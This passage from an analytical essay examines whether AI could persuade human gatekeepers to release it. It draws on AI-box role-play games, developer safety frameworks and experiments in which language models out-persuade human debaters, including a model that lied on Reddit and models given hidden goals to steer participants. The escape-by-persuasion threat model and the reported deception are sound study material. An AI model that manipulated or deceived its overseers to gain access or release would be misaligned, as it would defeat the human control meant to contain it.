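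Some players let a third person read the game log. Leotal, an earlier opponent of Tuxedage, read the SoundLogic log and confirmed that Tuxedage had followed the rules. Alexei did the same for the first anonymous game. These readers belonged to the same community as the players, but their confirmation makes a secret payment less likely. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage also both reported defeats that embarrassed them. Together, this evidence makes outright fraud in all the games an unlikely explanation for the results.

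pinkgothic's published log, with its gaps, shows the value of openness. The players had to reconstruct part of the conversation from memory, because pinkgothic hadn't saved it and Tarwedge's computer restarted midway. pinkgothic then asked an acquaintance to review the game. The reviewer accepted the win but worried about the starting scenario, in which the gatekeeper led the project and trusted the competent staff who had built the AI. That might have made release seem safer than it should have. With a secret game, nobody outside could have raised this objection.

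Unreported games are a more serious problem than dishonest reports. A gatekeeper who says "no" for two hours has little to write about. Two commenters on Datawitch's post mentioned earlier games they had won as gatekeepers, and one of them suspected publication bias, the tendency to report surprising results and leave out dull ones. If the unreported games were 50 gatekeeper wins and no AI wins, the AI's success rate would fall from 53 percent to 12 percent. Nobody knows how many games went unreported, so the 8 AI wins in 15 reported games cannot be used to estimate how often gatekeepers give in.

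The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky preferred opponents who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine how any AI would persuade them. Nearly all the known later players came from LessWrong, where people pride themselves on following an argument wherever it leads. Several commenters there suspected that this made them easier to beat than the general public. The gatekeepers, however, expected the opposite. Before playing, SoundLogic gave a question-answering superintelligence a 30 percent chance of beating SoundLogic and a 70 percent chance of beating an average person. No data supports either guess, but staff at an AI company may resemble LessWrong's members more than they resemble the public.

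### Whether a fictional release resembles a real one

No gatekeeper believed that typing the words would release anything. Tarwedge would only be ending a story by releasing pinkgothic's AI, whereas a city may suffer if the engineer at the power company approves a connection. Someone absorbed in role-play may even ask what their character would do, and release the AI because it makes a better or kinder ending. Tarwedge and pinkgothic were regular role-play partners, and pinkgothic observed that Tarwedge's investment in the character made it harder to step outside the story and refuse.

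Among the 12 games whose reports give a stake or suggest that there was none, the AI won 5 of the 7 played for $40 or less but only 1 of the 5 played for hundreds or thousands of dollars. This is weak evidence that higher stakes make gatekeepers harder to persuade, because a gap at least this large in that direction would appear about one time in eight by chance even if stakes made no difference. The games also differed in other ways. According to *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky's high-paying opponents seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. Alexei had obtained a change in the rules, and the $750 would have gone to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports Yudkowsky's work, so losing it might not have hurt much. After these defeats, Tuxedage raised the price to $3,000 to play and $3,000 more for a win. If the two later wins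 took place at that price, the AI's high-stakes record would be 3 out of 7.

A reader of Datawitch's post offered to play gatekeeper for much higher stakes. An AI player could risk $1,000 to win $10,000, or up to ten times those amounts. The bet would be profitable on average for anyone with more than about a 9 percent chance of winning. A second reader offered similar odds. One person declined because they expected to lose. This is some evidence that people who know the game doubt a human can beat a gatekeeper with $10,000 at risk. But several former AI players found the experience so unpleasant that they might refuse for other reasons. Yudkowsky stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

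Another commenter compared the games with prisons, where inmates have many chances to talk guards into letting them out and almost always fail. The comparison is a useful corrective to the games because a guard who gives in commits a crime and probably loses their job, as a real gatekeeper might. But most prisoners are not exceptional persuaders, and guards do not have to listen to them for two hours.

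The rule that the gatekeeper must keep listening is also a problem, because the AI player can win by making the conversation unbearable. Double planned to make the game so unpleasant that the gatekeeper would concede to end it. DaemonicSigil did not give in, and Double eventually forfeited. A commenter objected that a real gatekeeper would turn away and call for the AI to be shut down. Double admitted that the plan broke the spirit of the test and said the aim had been to win. If the plan had worked, it would have shown only that people will accept a small loss to escape an unpleasant evening.

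Tuxedage tightened the rules for gatekeepers slightly further, banning them from doing other things during the game or typing "k" after every message without considering it. Tuxedage thought this only slightly improved the AI's chances, because a good player would win a curious gatekeeper's attention anyway. Still, some of the later wins came under easier conditions for the AI than the original protocol allows.

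### The AI player's handicaps

On the other hand, the AI player is only a human, usually working alone and often typing under great strain. A capable AI could read faster, answer instantly, remember everything and talk to the gatekeeper every day. Datawitch makes this comparison, imagining an eight-hour shift of talking to such an AI instead of a single four-hour game. The rule about voluntary release is another large handicap. An AI player who persuaded the gatekeeper to approve a harmful blueprint or grant a narrow internet connection would lose the game, though a real AI might then no longer need the gatekeeper. Datawitch concludes that wins under these conditions are at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could win too.

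It is reasonable to infer that if some humans can occasionally persuade a forewarned person in a few hours, a better persuader with more time should succeed more often. It is less clear that what worked for the human players would work for a machine, because some of those players already knew each other. Datawitch shared a home with Ra, and Tarwedge was used to playing sad stories with pinkgothic. Tuxedage advises gatekeepers never to play with friends, because friends know each other's weak points and find it harder to withhold sympathy. An engineer may have no such bond with an AI, or may have formed one over a year of working with it.

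The gatekeepers' predictions are more informative than the win rate. Four of them estimated the AI player's chances beforehand. Tarwedge said 0 percent, the first anonymous gatekeeper less than 1 percent, Alexei 2 percent, and SoundLogic 1 percent, raised to 10 percent after hearing about earlier games. Tarwedge and SoundLogic then lost, and the other two reported that they nearly did. Selective reporting could exaggerate the pattern, since a confident gatekeeper who wins easily may never write about it. Still, these cases show that a person can be sincerely certain of refusing and give in a few hours later. Alexei won, but concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate one's chance of being persuaded.

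The AI players were overconfident too. Tuxedage estimated an 85 percent chance of beating the first anonymous gatekeeper and lost. After a defeat or a near miss, gatekeepers often went from doubting that an AI could win to being almost sure it would. SoundLogic's estimate of the chance that a superintelligence would win a similar game rose from 30 percent to at least 99 percent. A two-hour game against a skilled human cannot justify that much confidence about a superintelligence, since nobody has built one.

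### Which reading of the claim the games support

Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and like other anecdotes, they are best used to show that something can happen. They support the weak claim that some AI could persuade some gatekeepers. Human players have persuaded several people who had firmly resolved to refuse, and nothing suggests that only a human could do so. The support is indirect, because the gatekeepers gave up only a fictional secret weapon and, at most, some money.

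The games do not establish the middle claim, about most gatekeepers, because the record leaves out an unknown number of games and nobody chose the players to resemble real gatekeepers. The refusals show that good human persuaders cannot move everyone, but this does not refute the strong claim, because its defenders never said that humans could. The AI players' wins do weaken one popular argument against the strong claim, that a person who has made up their mind can always just say no, because every gatekeeper who lost had that option.

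A controlled experiment could provide much better evidence, but there is no known example in which a language model plays the AI and humans play the gatekeepers. The closest studies test other kinds of persuasion. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) includes role-play conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to support one of several competing proposals, such as a plan to speed up the development of language models. The person being persuaded has a preference but is not acting as a gatekeeper.

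An AI-box experiment could borrow methods from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI systems beat elite debaters at changing political opinions. They randomly assigned people to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic, and didn't tell them whether their partner was human. They also disabled copying and pasting, which would have prevented Tuxedage from pasting in anything from a prepared script, and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply.

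For a box experiment, researchers could recruit gatekeepers from outside the AI safety community, pay them well for refusing, and randomly assign some to an AI that asks for release. The others would talk to the same AI about something else, with the same option to release it, to show how many people do so out of curiosity or boredom. The researchers would publish every result. Even if 30 out of 30 gatekeepers refused, the true release rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. The researchers would also still have to find a stake that people cared about as much as a real disaster.

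## Whether superhuman persuasion comes before general intelligence

People played the AI in those games, and a machine might argue much better or much worse than they did. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reproduces his post. Altman thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" but, as Fox News noted at the time, did not elaborate.

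The order matters to anyone who relies on gatekeepers. If persuasion comes first, a company might judge an AI harmless because it is poor at hacking and research, then discover that it is very good at persuading engineers. If persuasion comes late, an AI seeking the connection may already be able to break through the network's defences without having to persuade anyone.

Part of Altman's prediction is true by definition. An AI that outdid people at everything would also outdo them at persuasion, so superhuman persuasion can't arrive after superhuman general intelligence. His claim that it will arrive "well before" could turn out to be wrong.

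By October 2025, Altman had come to worry more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, as he explained in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

### Why it might come early or late

Altman's post gives no reasons, but there are some good ones. Language models could write fluently long before they could reason reliably, and persuasion depends heavily on fluent language. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research organization Forethought, describes two tests of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Both used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. OpenAI contractors rated the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran the model on the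 forum, where it reached the 98th percentile at changing real users' minds, even though it was far from able to solve open problems in mathematics. It also lied freely, posing as a rape victim in one case and a trauma counsellor in another. Lies like these would not help an AI whose gatekeeper knows it is an AI.

Models are also trained on huge numbers of debates, negotiations and sales pitches, often with the listener's reply.

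Developers also train chatbots on human approval. People compare answers, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Raters can't always tell a correct answer from a convincing one, so this training can reward convincing answers even if nobody set out to teach persuasion. But agreeing with people also wins their approval, so a chatbot trained this way may tend to praise an engineer's caution when the engineer doesn't want to open a connection.

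There is also reason to expect persuasion to come late. A model that has read a great deal about people can predict what they are likely to say. To persuade the engineer, it needs to know what this particular engineer would do in response to each message it could send. It can't learn much about that from text that other people wrote for other purposes.

An AI could learn persuasion by practising, though feedback comes more slowly than in mathematics, as noted earlier. Practice on other AIs is cheap but may teach tricks that work only on AIs. Practice on people is slower, but a leading AI company could easily afford it. A million ten-minute conversations would take about 167,000 hours of people's time, or roughly $3.3 million at $20 an hour. Spending more would do little to speed up feedback on outcomes that take months to appear, such as whether an engineer who has refused 50 times gives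 in on the 51st. Slow feedback could therefore delay superhuman persuasion mainly in long relationships, and gives little reason to expect a delay in short chats.

People also learn to discount tactics they have met before, whereas a mathematical problem stays the same however many times an AI attempts it. Outside experiments, people can stop reading, and Tadepalli thinks this largely explains why AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to elections and social media.

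### What would count as superhuman

These reasons point to different dates for different kinds of persuasion, so the prediction can't be judged without a definition. Linch sets out four rough tiers of ability:

- The median human.
- The median professional at their own work, such as a salesperson making sales.
- The best humans, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, or Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion.
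- Genuinely superhuman persuasion, which is meaningfully better than all of these in several important respects.

Linch's best guess is that AI in September 2026 was between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues had already shown AI beating elite debaters, but Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, holding the attention of large audiences and founding new ideologies or religions. Linch also gives more weight to the apparently small effects of AI persuasion in the world than to experiments, which use contrived settings.

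The estimate is an overall impression, and Linch reports moderate uncertainty about it. It also averages over many skills, some of which would help far more than others against a gatekeeper. An AI that could not found a religion or charm a television audience might still be excellent at arguing with one engineer by text. And if AI has little effect on the public mainly because people ignore it, it may have more effect on engineers who have to read every request. For a company with such engineers, the experiments may be a better guide than the broad estimate, although the participants had much less reason to refuse than the engineers would.

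OpenAI used a more demanding definition. Two months after Altman's post, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a document on catastrophic risks from its models, set out four levels of persuasive ability. A model at the lowest level is about as persuasive as a low-quality article. The second level corresponds to typical human writing or conversation, and the third to a "country-wide change agent" who could swing elections. At the top level, "Critical", a model could get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. OpenAI described this as "a superhuman persuasive threat". Nothing shows that Altman had this definition in mind, but it is the closest thing to an official definition from his company.

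The table compares three standards that people might mean by "superhuman persuasion".

| Standard | What an AI would have to do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat experts in a short text chat | Shift opinions further than skilled human persuaders do in the same time | Met, on UK policy issues |
| Beat the best humans across settings | Outdo the leading diplomats, politicians and writers at several kinds of persuasion | Not met, in Linch's judgement |
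| Get people to act against their own interests | Persuade almost anyone (OpenAI), or do meaningfully better than trained humans | No direct test known |

The standard in the last row matters most for gatekeepers, but it is also the hardest to test. Researchers can hardly run the required experiment, because they would have to let an AI talk people into doing themselves real harm and then let trained humans try the same thing. Linch mentions both practical and ethical limits on how fully a laboratory can bring out a model's persuasive abilities.

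### The opposite prediction

As discussed earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will do no better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the same prediction for forecasting, where they compare AI particularly with teams of humans, and especially with teams that have simple automated tools. An AI that beat a single con artist would therefore not clearly prove them wrong. They do not appear to have revised the prediction since.

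Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stay in control because they do not expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves. They describe the control problem as much more tractable on that view, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". If their prediction about persuasion failed, one of their reasons for expecting people to stay in control would be weaker. But they also propose many safeguards that don't depend on anyone resisting an argument, such as giving each system access only to what its task requires.

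Altman and his critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, could all be right. AI could become far better than people at changing opinions, as Altman expected, but no better than a trained human at getting someone to ruin themselves. Their views conflict only if "superhuman persuasion" includes persuading people against their interests. Even then, the answer depends on the standard, because OpenAI's "Critical" level is absolute, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people.

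Suppose that trained con artists can get 5 percent of engineers to make a forbidden connection and an AI can get 15 percent. That result would refute Narayanan and Kapoor, or at least come close, though the AI would still be far from persuading "almost anyone". But in a company with 20 such engineers, the chance that at least one gives in would rise from 64 to 96 percent, assuming their decisions are independent. A company could therefore be in serious trouble long before its AI reached OpenAI's highest level.

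### What the record does to "before"

Altman was right by the first standard in the table. AI had beaten experts in text conversations by June 2026, and in December no AI was yet better than the best people at nearly everything. Persuasion's lead over general intelligence may be longer than those dates suggest. According to Linch, the AI systems in the experiments included GPT-4o, so some of this persuasive ability may have existed for about two years before anyone measured it against elite debaters.

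On tasks of comparable difficulty, AI became superhuman at mathematics before persuasion. In September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. These problems had defeated the best mathematicians for generations. The task in the persuasion experiments was easier, since many people can change a stranger's opinion on a policy by a few points, though AI did it better. A comparable feat of persuasion might be talking two hostile governments into a peace that every diplomat had failed to get, and no AI has done anything like that.

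Altman could still be right despite this, because mathematics is only part of general intelligence, and AI could surpass the best human persuaders before it surpasses people at everything else. But this evidence counts against a common assumption behind his prediction, that talking is easy for machines and rigorous thought is hard. The order of progress so far fits the argument about feedback better. AI improved fastest where a computer could check its work, and it improved at persuasion where researchers could measure the result within minutes. Tadepalli similarly distinguishes checkable tasks from "fuzzy" ones, and treats persuasion as a rare fuzzy task where study results can be compared with events outside the studies.

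If that pattern continues, the first dangerously persuasive AI will probably already be an outstanding scientist and programmer. Elon Musk seems to assume this in an October 2026 statement, which Tadepalli also reproduces, that many people, perhaps including Musk, would fall to "super persuasive super intelligences". Such an AI would in some ways be harder for a gatekeeper to resist than a smooth talker who knows very little, because it would usually be right about technical matters and the gatekeeper would often have good reason to defer to it.

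### How developers treat the risk

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or below on every risk after safeguards, and would further develop only those that scored "high" or below. Under those rules, if a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests, OpenAI could not have released it or developed it further until the company reduced the danger.

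In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its usage rules. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the removal the big change he was "definitely not okay with". He pointed out that OpenAI had not even included persuasion among the less developed risks it planned to study.

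OpenAI's decision makes more sense for propaganda than for gatekeepers. Influence campaigns usually take time, and opponents can answer them, so their harm is seldom instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The harm from a false grant can be both, if an AI uses an unrestricted connection to copy itself elsewhere. The replacement measures also suit propaganda better. Campaign rules and misuse investigations target customers who use a model to influence other people. The Model Spec covers the model's own conduct but helps only if the model follows it, and companies employ gatekeepers partly in case a model doesn't.

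In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company was changing the framework again, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The changes Axios described concerned monitoring, security and earlier safeguards in training, and did not include restoring persuasion to the framework.

Persuasion has come back in another document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a similar California law. Both call for developers to describe how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four such risks, with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for most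 of these but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, which leave traces across many accounts, but monitoring may reveal one engineer's mistaken approval only after the damage is done.

OpenAI's risk tiers for loss of control do not mention an AI obtaining permission from its overseers by argument, though that might seem to belong there. They cover deceiving people, hiding flaws in software and evading monitoring.

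Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 and kept it in the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach it, because it expects that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. Like OpenAI's criteria, this reasoning fits mass manipulation better than a single decision by a gatekeeper.

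Google DeepMind tests for manipulation on human participants, in experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues. One group talks to an AI that has a goal but isn't explicitly told to manipulate, and another talks to one that is (Google DeepMind, 2026). The frequency of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much people changed, so a company can't estimate how dangerous a model is to its gatekeepers by counting manipulative sentences in transcripts. It also can't tell from an average shift whether a model has crossed Google DeepMind's threshold, because the threshold uses the word "substantially" without giving a number.

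Google DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse. Even when a model has clearly crossed the manipulation threshold, the company requires the related deployment safeguards only if it releases the model externally, and a gatekeeper on its own staff would usually be dealing with a model used internally. Separate rules on misalignment do cover high-risk internal use. They apply once a model can get round "basic oversight mechanisms" and understands its situation well enough to undermine human control. It is unclear whether these conditions cover a model that openly asks an engineer for a connection and talks the engineer into agreeing.

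## How far language models change people's minds in experiments

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model can "substantially" change beliefs and behaviour, and experiments are the best available way to measure that. In some experiments, humans attempt the same task as the model. That comparison is useful to a company, which probably knows more about how its staff cope with persuasive people than with persuasive machines.

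### Results up to 2025

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories, including that NASA faked the moon landings. The effect lasted at least two months, and few studies had followed participants for that long before Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted theirs in 2026.

GPT-4 may have succeeded in those conversations because it was arguing for the truth. Costello and other colleagues tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the AI as more informative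 than those who heard the case against it. But all of the participants started out uncertain about the theory, so the result is little evidence about people who have made up their minds.

In 2025 Salvi and colleagues published a study comparing GPT-4 with human persuaders, in which 900 people talked with GPT-4 or with another person. According to a summary in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 succeeded 64.4 percent of the time when it had personal information about the other person, and its odds of persuading them were 81.2 percent higher than those of a human without such information. These two figures are almost certainly the same finding, because 64.4 to 35.6 is odds of 1.81 to 1, or 81 percent better than even. If so, the 64.4 percent is how often GPT-4 did better than a human, not the share of people who changed their minds.

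Unpaid human persuaders may not try very hard, so *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with humans who were paid for success. The persuaders tried to steer people towards particular answers in a quiz. People gave the intended answer 67.5 percent of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was persuading them, compared with 59.9 percent for the paid humans. DeepSeek v3 did not significantly outperform the paid humans overall.

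*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* examined why some chatbots persuade better than others. As Akbulut and colleagues summarize it, the main factor was how rich in facts the replies were, rather than the size of the model.

At the end of 2025 it was still unclear whether models or humans were better persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero and would be half a point if opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points. But results varied across the studies much more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. It is also dated, because Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching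 for studies in May 2025 and 5 of their 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the 12 compared single written messages, in which a model cannot answer objections or keep supplying new arguments.

### AI against expert persuaders

The experiments in which AI beat elite debaters were a much harder test. Hackenburg and colleagues released the paper in June 2026 and have since revised it. They ran four studies, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners, and registered their analysis plans before collecting the data.

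In the first three studies, each listener discussed a UK policy by text, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers instructed them to persuade by giving information.

The table gives the shift that each group of humans produced, compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved people.

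| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance, after a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
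| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last two columns add up to AI's own effect, which was about 13 points (nearly 14 in the study with the coached debaters). Ordinary people with no preparation had more than a third of that effect, and the debaters had almost two-thirds.

The tournament helps check whether the researchers had missed the best natural persuaders. They had 1,154 online workers compete over four rounds and 9,475 conversations, then invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. This group did better than ordinary workers but was still much less persuasive than the AI. Individuals within the same group also differed very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If a few people are far more persuasive than everyone else, as the AI Futures Project argued, the difference barely shows in short text conversations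 with strangers, though great persuaders may need more time or need to be seen and heard.

Coaching helped debaters surprisingly little. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations, see how far each one had shifted the other person's view, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. A company should therefore not assume that someone who has studied an AI's methods can argue as well as it does. The experiment did not test whether studying those methods helps people resist them.

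AI's advantage over humans was largest among listeners who disagreed most at the start. It was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, although people who already agree have less room to move. The earlier finding that AI won over 48 percent of initial opponents may sound larger than it was, because a person who goes from 45 to 55 has changed sides. AI's advantage was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. An engineer's expertise might therefore help a little, but this difference is no reason to expect expertise to cancel AI's advantage.

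Averages like these can hide very different reactions. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. They sorted 84 people into a group of 44, who ended up only about 4 points closer to the AI's position, and a group of 40, who moved about 44 points. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group well. The division may be less sharp than it looks, though, because the sorting method produces separate groups even when people form a continuum. The people who moved a lot did so early and then drifted partway back. If gatekeepers react in the same way, an engineer who has to wait before approving a request may regain some of their doubts.

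### Claim density

An AI limited to writing at human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues think the limits made the AI less persuasive by reducing *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims and the restricted one about 12.

Two other results fit this explanation. When the researchers restricted the AI, listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 or 7. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with AI and some with humans, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation between the groups' average persuasive effects. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent, which suggests that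 false claims help to persuade people too. Listeners were also poor at noticing false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

But a close correlation between 13 averages does not establish that extra claims cause extra persuasion, because the researchers never varied the number of claims on its own. The restriction made messages shorter and slower as well as less dense, and any of these changes could have mattered. For instance, listeners may have had more chance to think of objections when they had less to read and more time between messages. Within a single conversation, persuasion may even increase the number of claims, since a listener who is starting to agree may ask more questions and so hear more claims.

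The debaters' results also don't fit well with a simple version of the theory. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them. The debaters must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing their claims better.

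Even if making more claims does persuade people, the right defence depends on why. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possibilities. Each claim might add a little persuasion. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. If the third explanation is right, a company could warn its engineers that an AI can easily produce a long list, though a warning might not be enough. If the second is right, a warning would do little, and the company would have to limit how many different arguments the AI can try.

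### What remained months later

In September 2026, after 5 to 10 months had passed, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their earlier participants the same questions again, and 2,782 people from the first three studies answered. Among the conversations they could follow up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it shows fairly clearly that most of the persuasion wore off, and that AI's did not wear off faster than the human persuaders'.

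This is reassuring about elections held long after a conversation, but much less so about sign-off. An engineer who approves a connection 14 minutes into a conversation acts while the effect is at or near its strongest, and regretting it months later will not put the AI back in confinement. A forced delay would help only if much of the effect fades during the delay. A company would need to know how much remains the next morning, but the follow-up measured what was left after several months.

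### A donation of up to £1

People can change an opinion without giving anything up, so in the fourth study the researchers measured whether people would give away money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about an unrelated topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The researchers told Claude to focus on concrete facts about what donations achieve.

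Claude increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the unrelated chat, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. Most of Claude's advantage over the canvassers seems to have come from larger donations, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher. The researchers could no longer detect either effect when they gave participants a new £1 about four and a half months later.

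The experiment shows that AI's advantage can extend from stated opinions to a real choice. But the most anyone could lose was £1, and it went to a cause many people would be glad to support. Participants had not resolved to keep the money, and giving it away would harm no one else. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that larger stakes might produce a quite different result.

### When listeners had a reason to resist

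The participants in these four studies had no duty to refuse anything, and in the first three they lost nothing by changing their minds. No employer had trained them to expect pressure, and the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. They could also end the conversation after two exchanges. The power company's engineer has a duty to refuse, could lose a job and has been warned, all of which should make refusal more likely. But the engineer may also have worked with the AI for a year and may not be free to stop reading. The 13-point figure is therefore not a sound estimate of how far an AI could shift that engineer.

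A few other experiments come closer to the gatekeeper's situation because listeners had a reason to resist. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, participants earned money for correct answers, and the persuader argued for the wrong answer on about half the questions. Participants chose the wrong answer 46 percent of the time when Claude argued for it and 35 percent when a paid human did.

Those figures overstate the effect of persuasion, because participants who took the quiz alone also got about 30 percent of the questions wrong. Claude therefore caused about 15 extra mistakes per 100 questions, and the human persuaders about 8. A financial reason to resist did not protect everyone, though most people still avoided the wrong answers.

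The quiz takers also became harder to fool. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each one after that. Catching Claude out seems to have made quiz takers less likely to follow it. After they had stayed confident of a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with its later suggestions 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. This kind of learning would be little help against an AI that argued honestly for months and lied only about the one request that mattered.

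Paying people to choose well may also achieve little if the persuader controls the facts. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, listeners were given a set of values, such as favouring safety and disliking rapid development. They could earn $1 by picking whichever of three proposals best served those values, but they knew only some of the relevant facts. The persuader had all the facts and was trying to get them to pick a different proposal. To succeed, the persuader had to reveal some facts and withhold others.

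When persuaders could see what the listener knew and valued, listeners chose the proposal preferred by OpenAI's model o3 66 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for human persuaders. When persuaders could not, the rates were 51 and 34 percent, a difference that may be due to chance. The sample was only 184 games, and in some of them the persuader's proposal was also better for the listener than the listener's first choice.

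The listeners' average bonus was only 9 cents because they lacked the facts that would have led them to the best choice. Given what they had learned, they virtually never did worse than a perfectly logical listener would have done. An engineer who knows about a fault only from the AI's report is in much the same position, and neither a strong will nor a large bonus for correct decisions would supply the missing facts.

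In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, a model had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky investment fund. Participants could then put bonus money behind their decision, so their own pay was at stake, or appeared to be. In the finance studies, people who talked to the model were significantly more likely to commit money than people who read slanted information cards. The studies of public policy and health found no significant increase. Even in finance, committing the money was not clearly against participants' interests, because it could double, stay the same or halve, which is a good bet if the three outcomes are about equally likely. For a company, the variation between topics is more useful than the size of any one effect, because a model that fails to persuade people about health may still persuade them about money. Neither result is much evidence about whether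 a model could persuade someone to grant it network access.

Strong beliefs also offer some protection, but it is limited. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave undergraduates 30 puzzles, mostly about physics and probability. In one experiment, they then picked the puzzle each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average) and had an AI argue for the wrong answer. After talking with the AI for at most five minutes, 42 percent of the students switched to the wrong answer.

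Other students saw only a one-line, unexplained hint from the AI naming the wrong answer, and 17 percent of them also switched. People who abandon an answer because of such a hint were probably not committed to it, whatever confidence they had reported. Being sure of a fact is also different from having resolved to refuse a request. A student may switch because they reasonably believe that the AI knows more physics.

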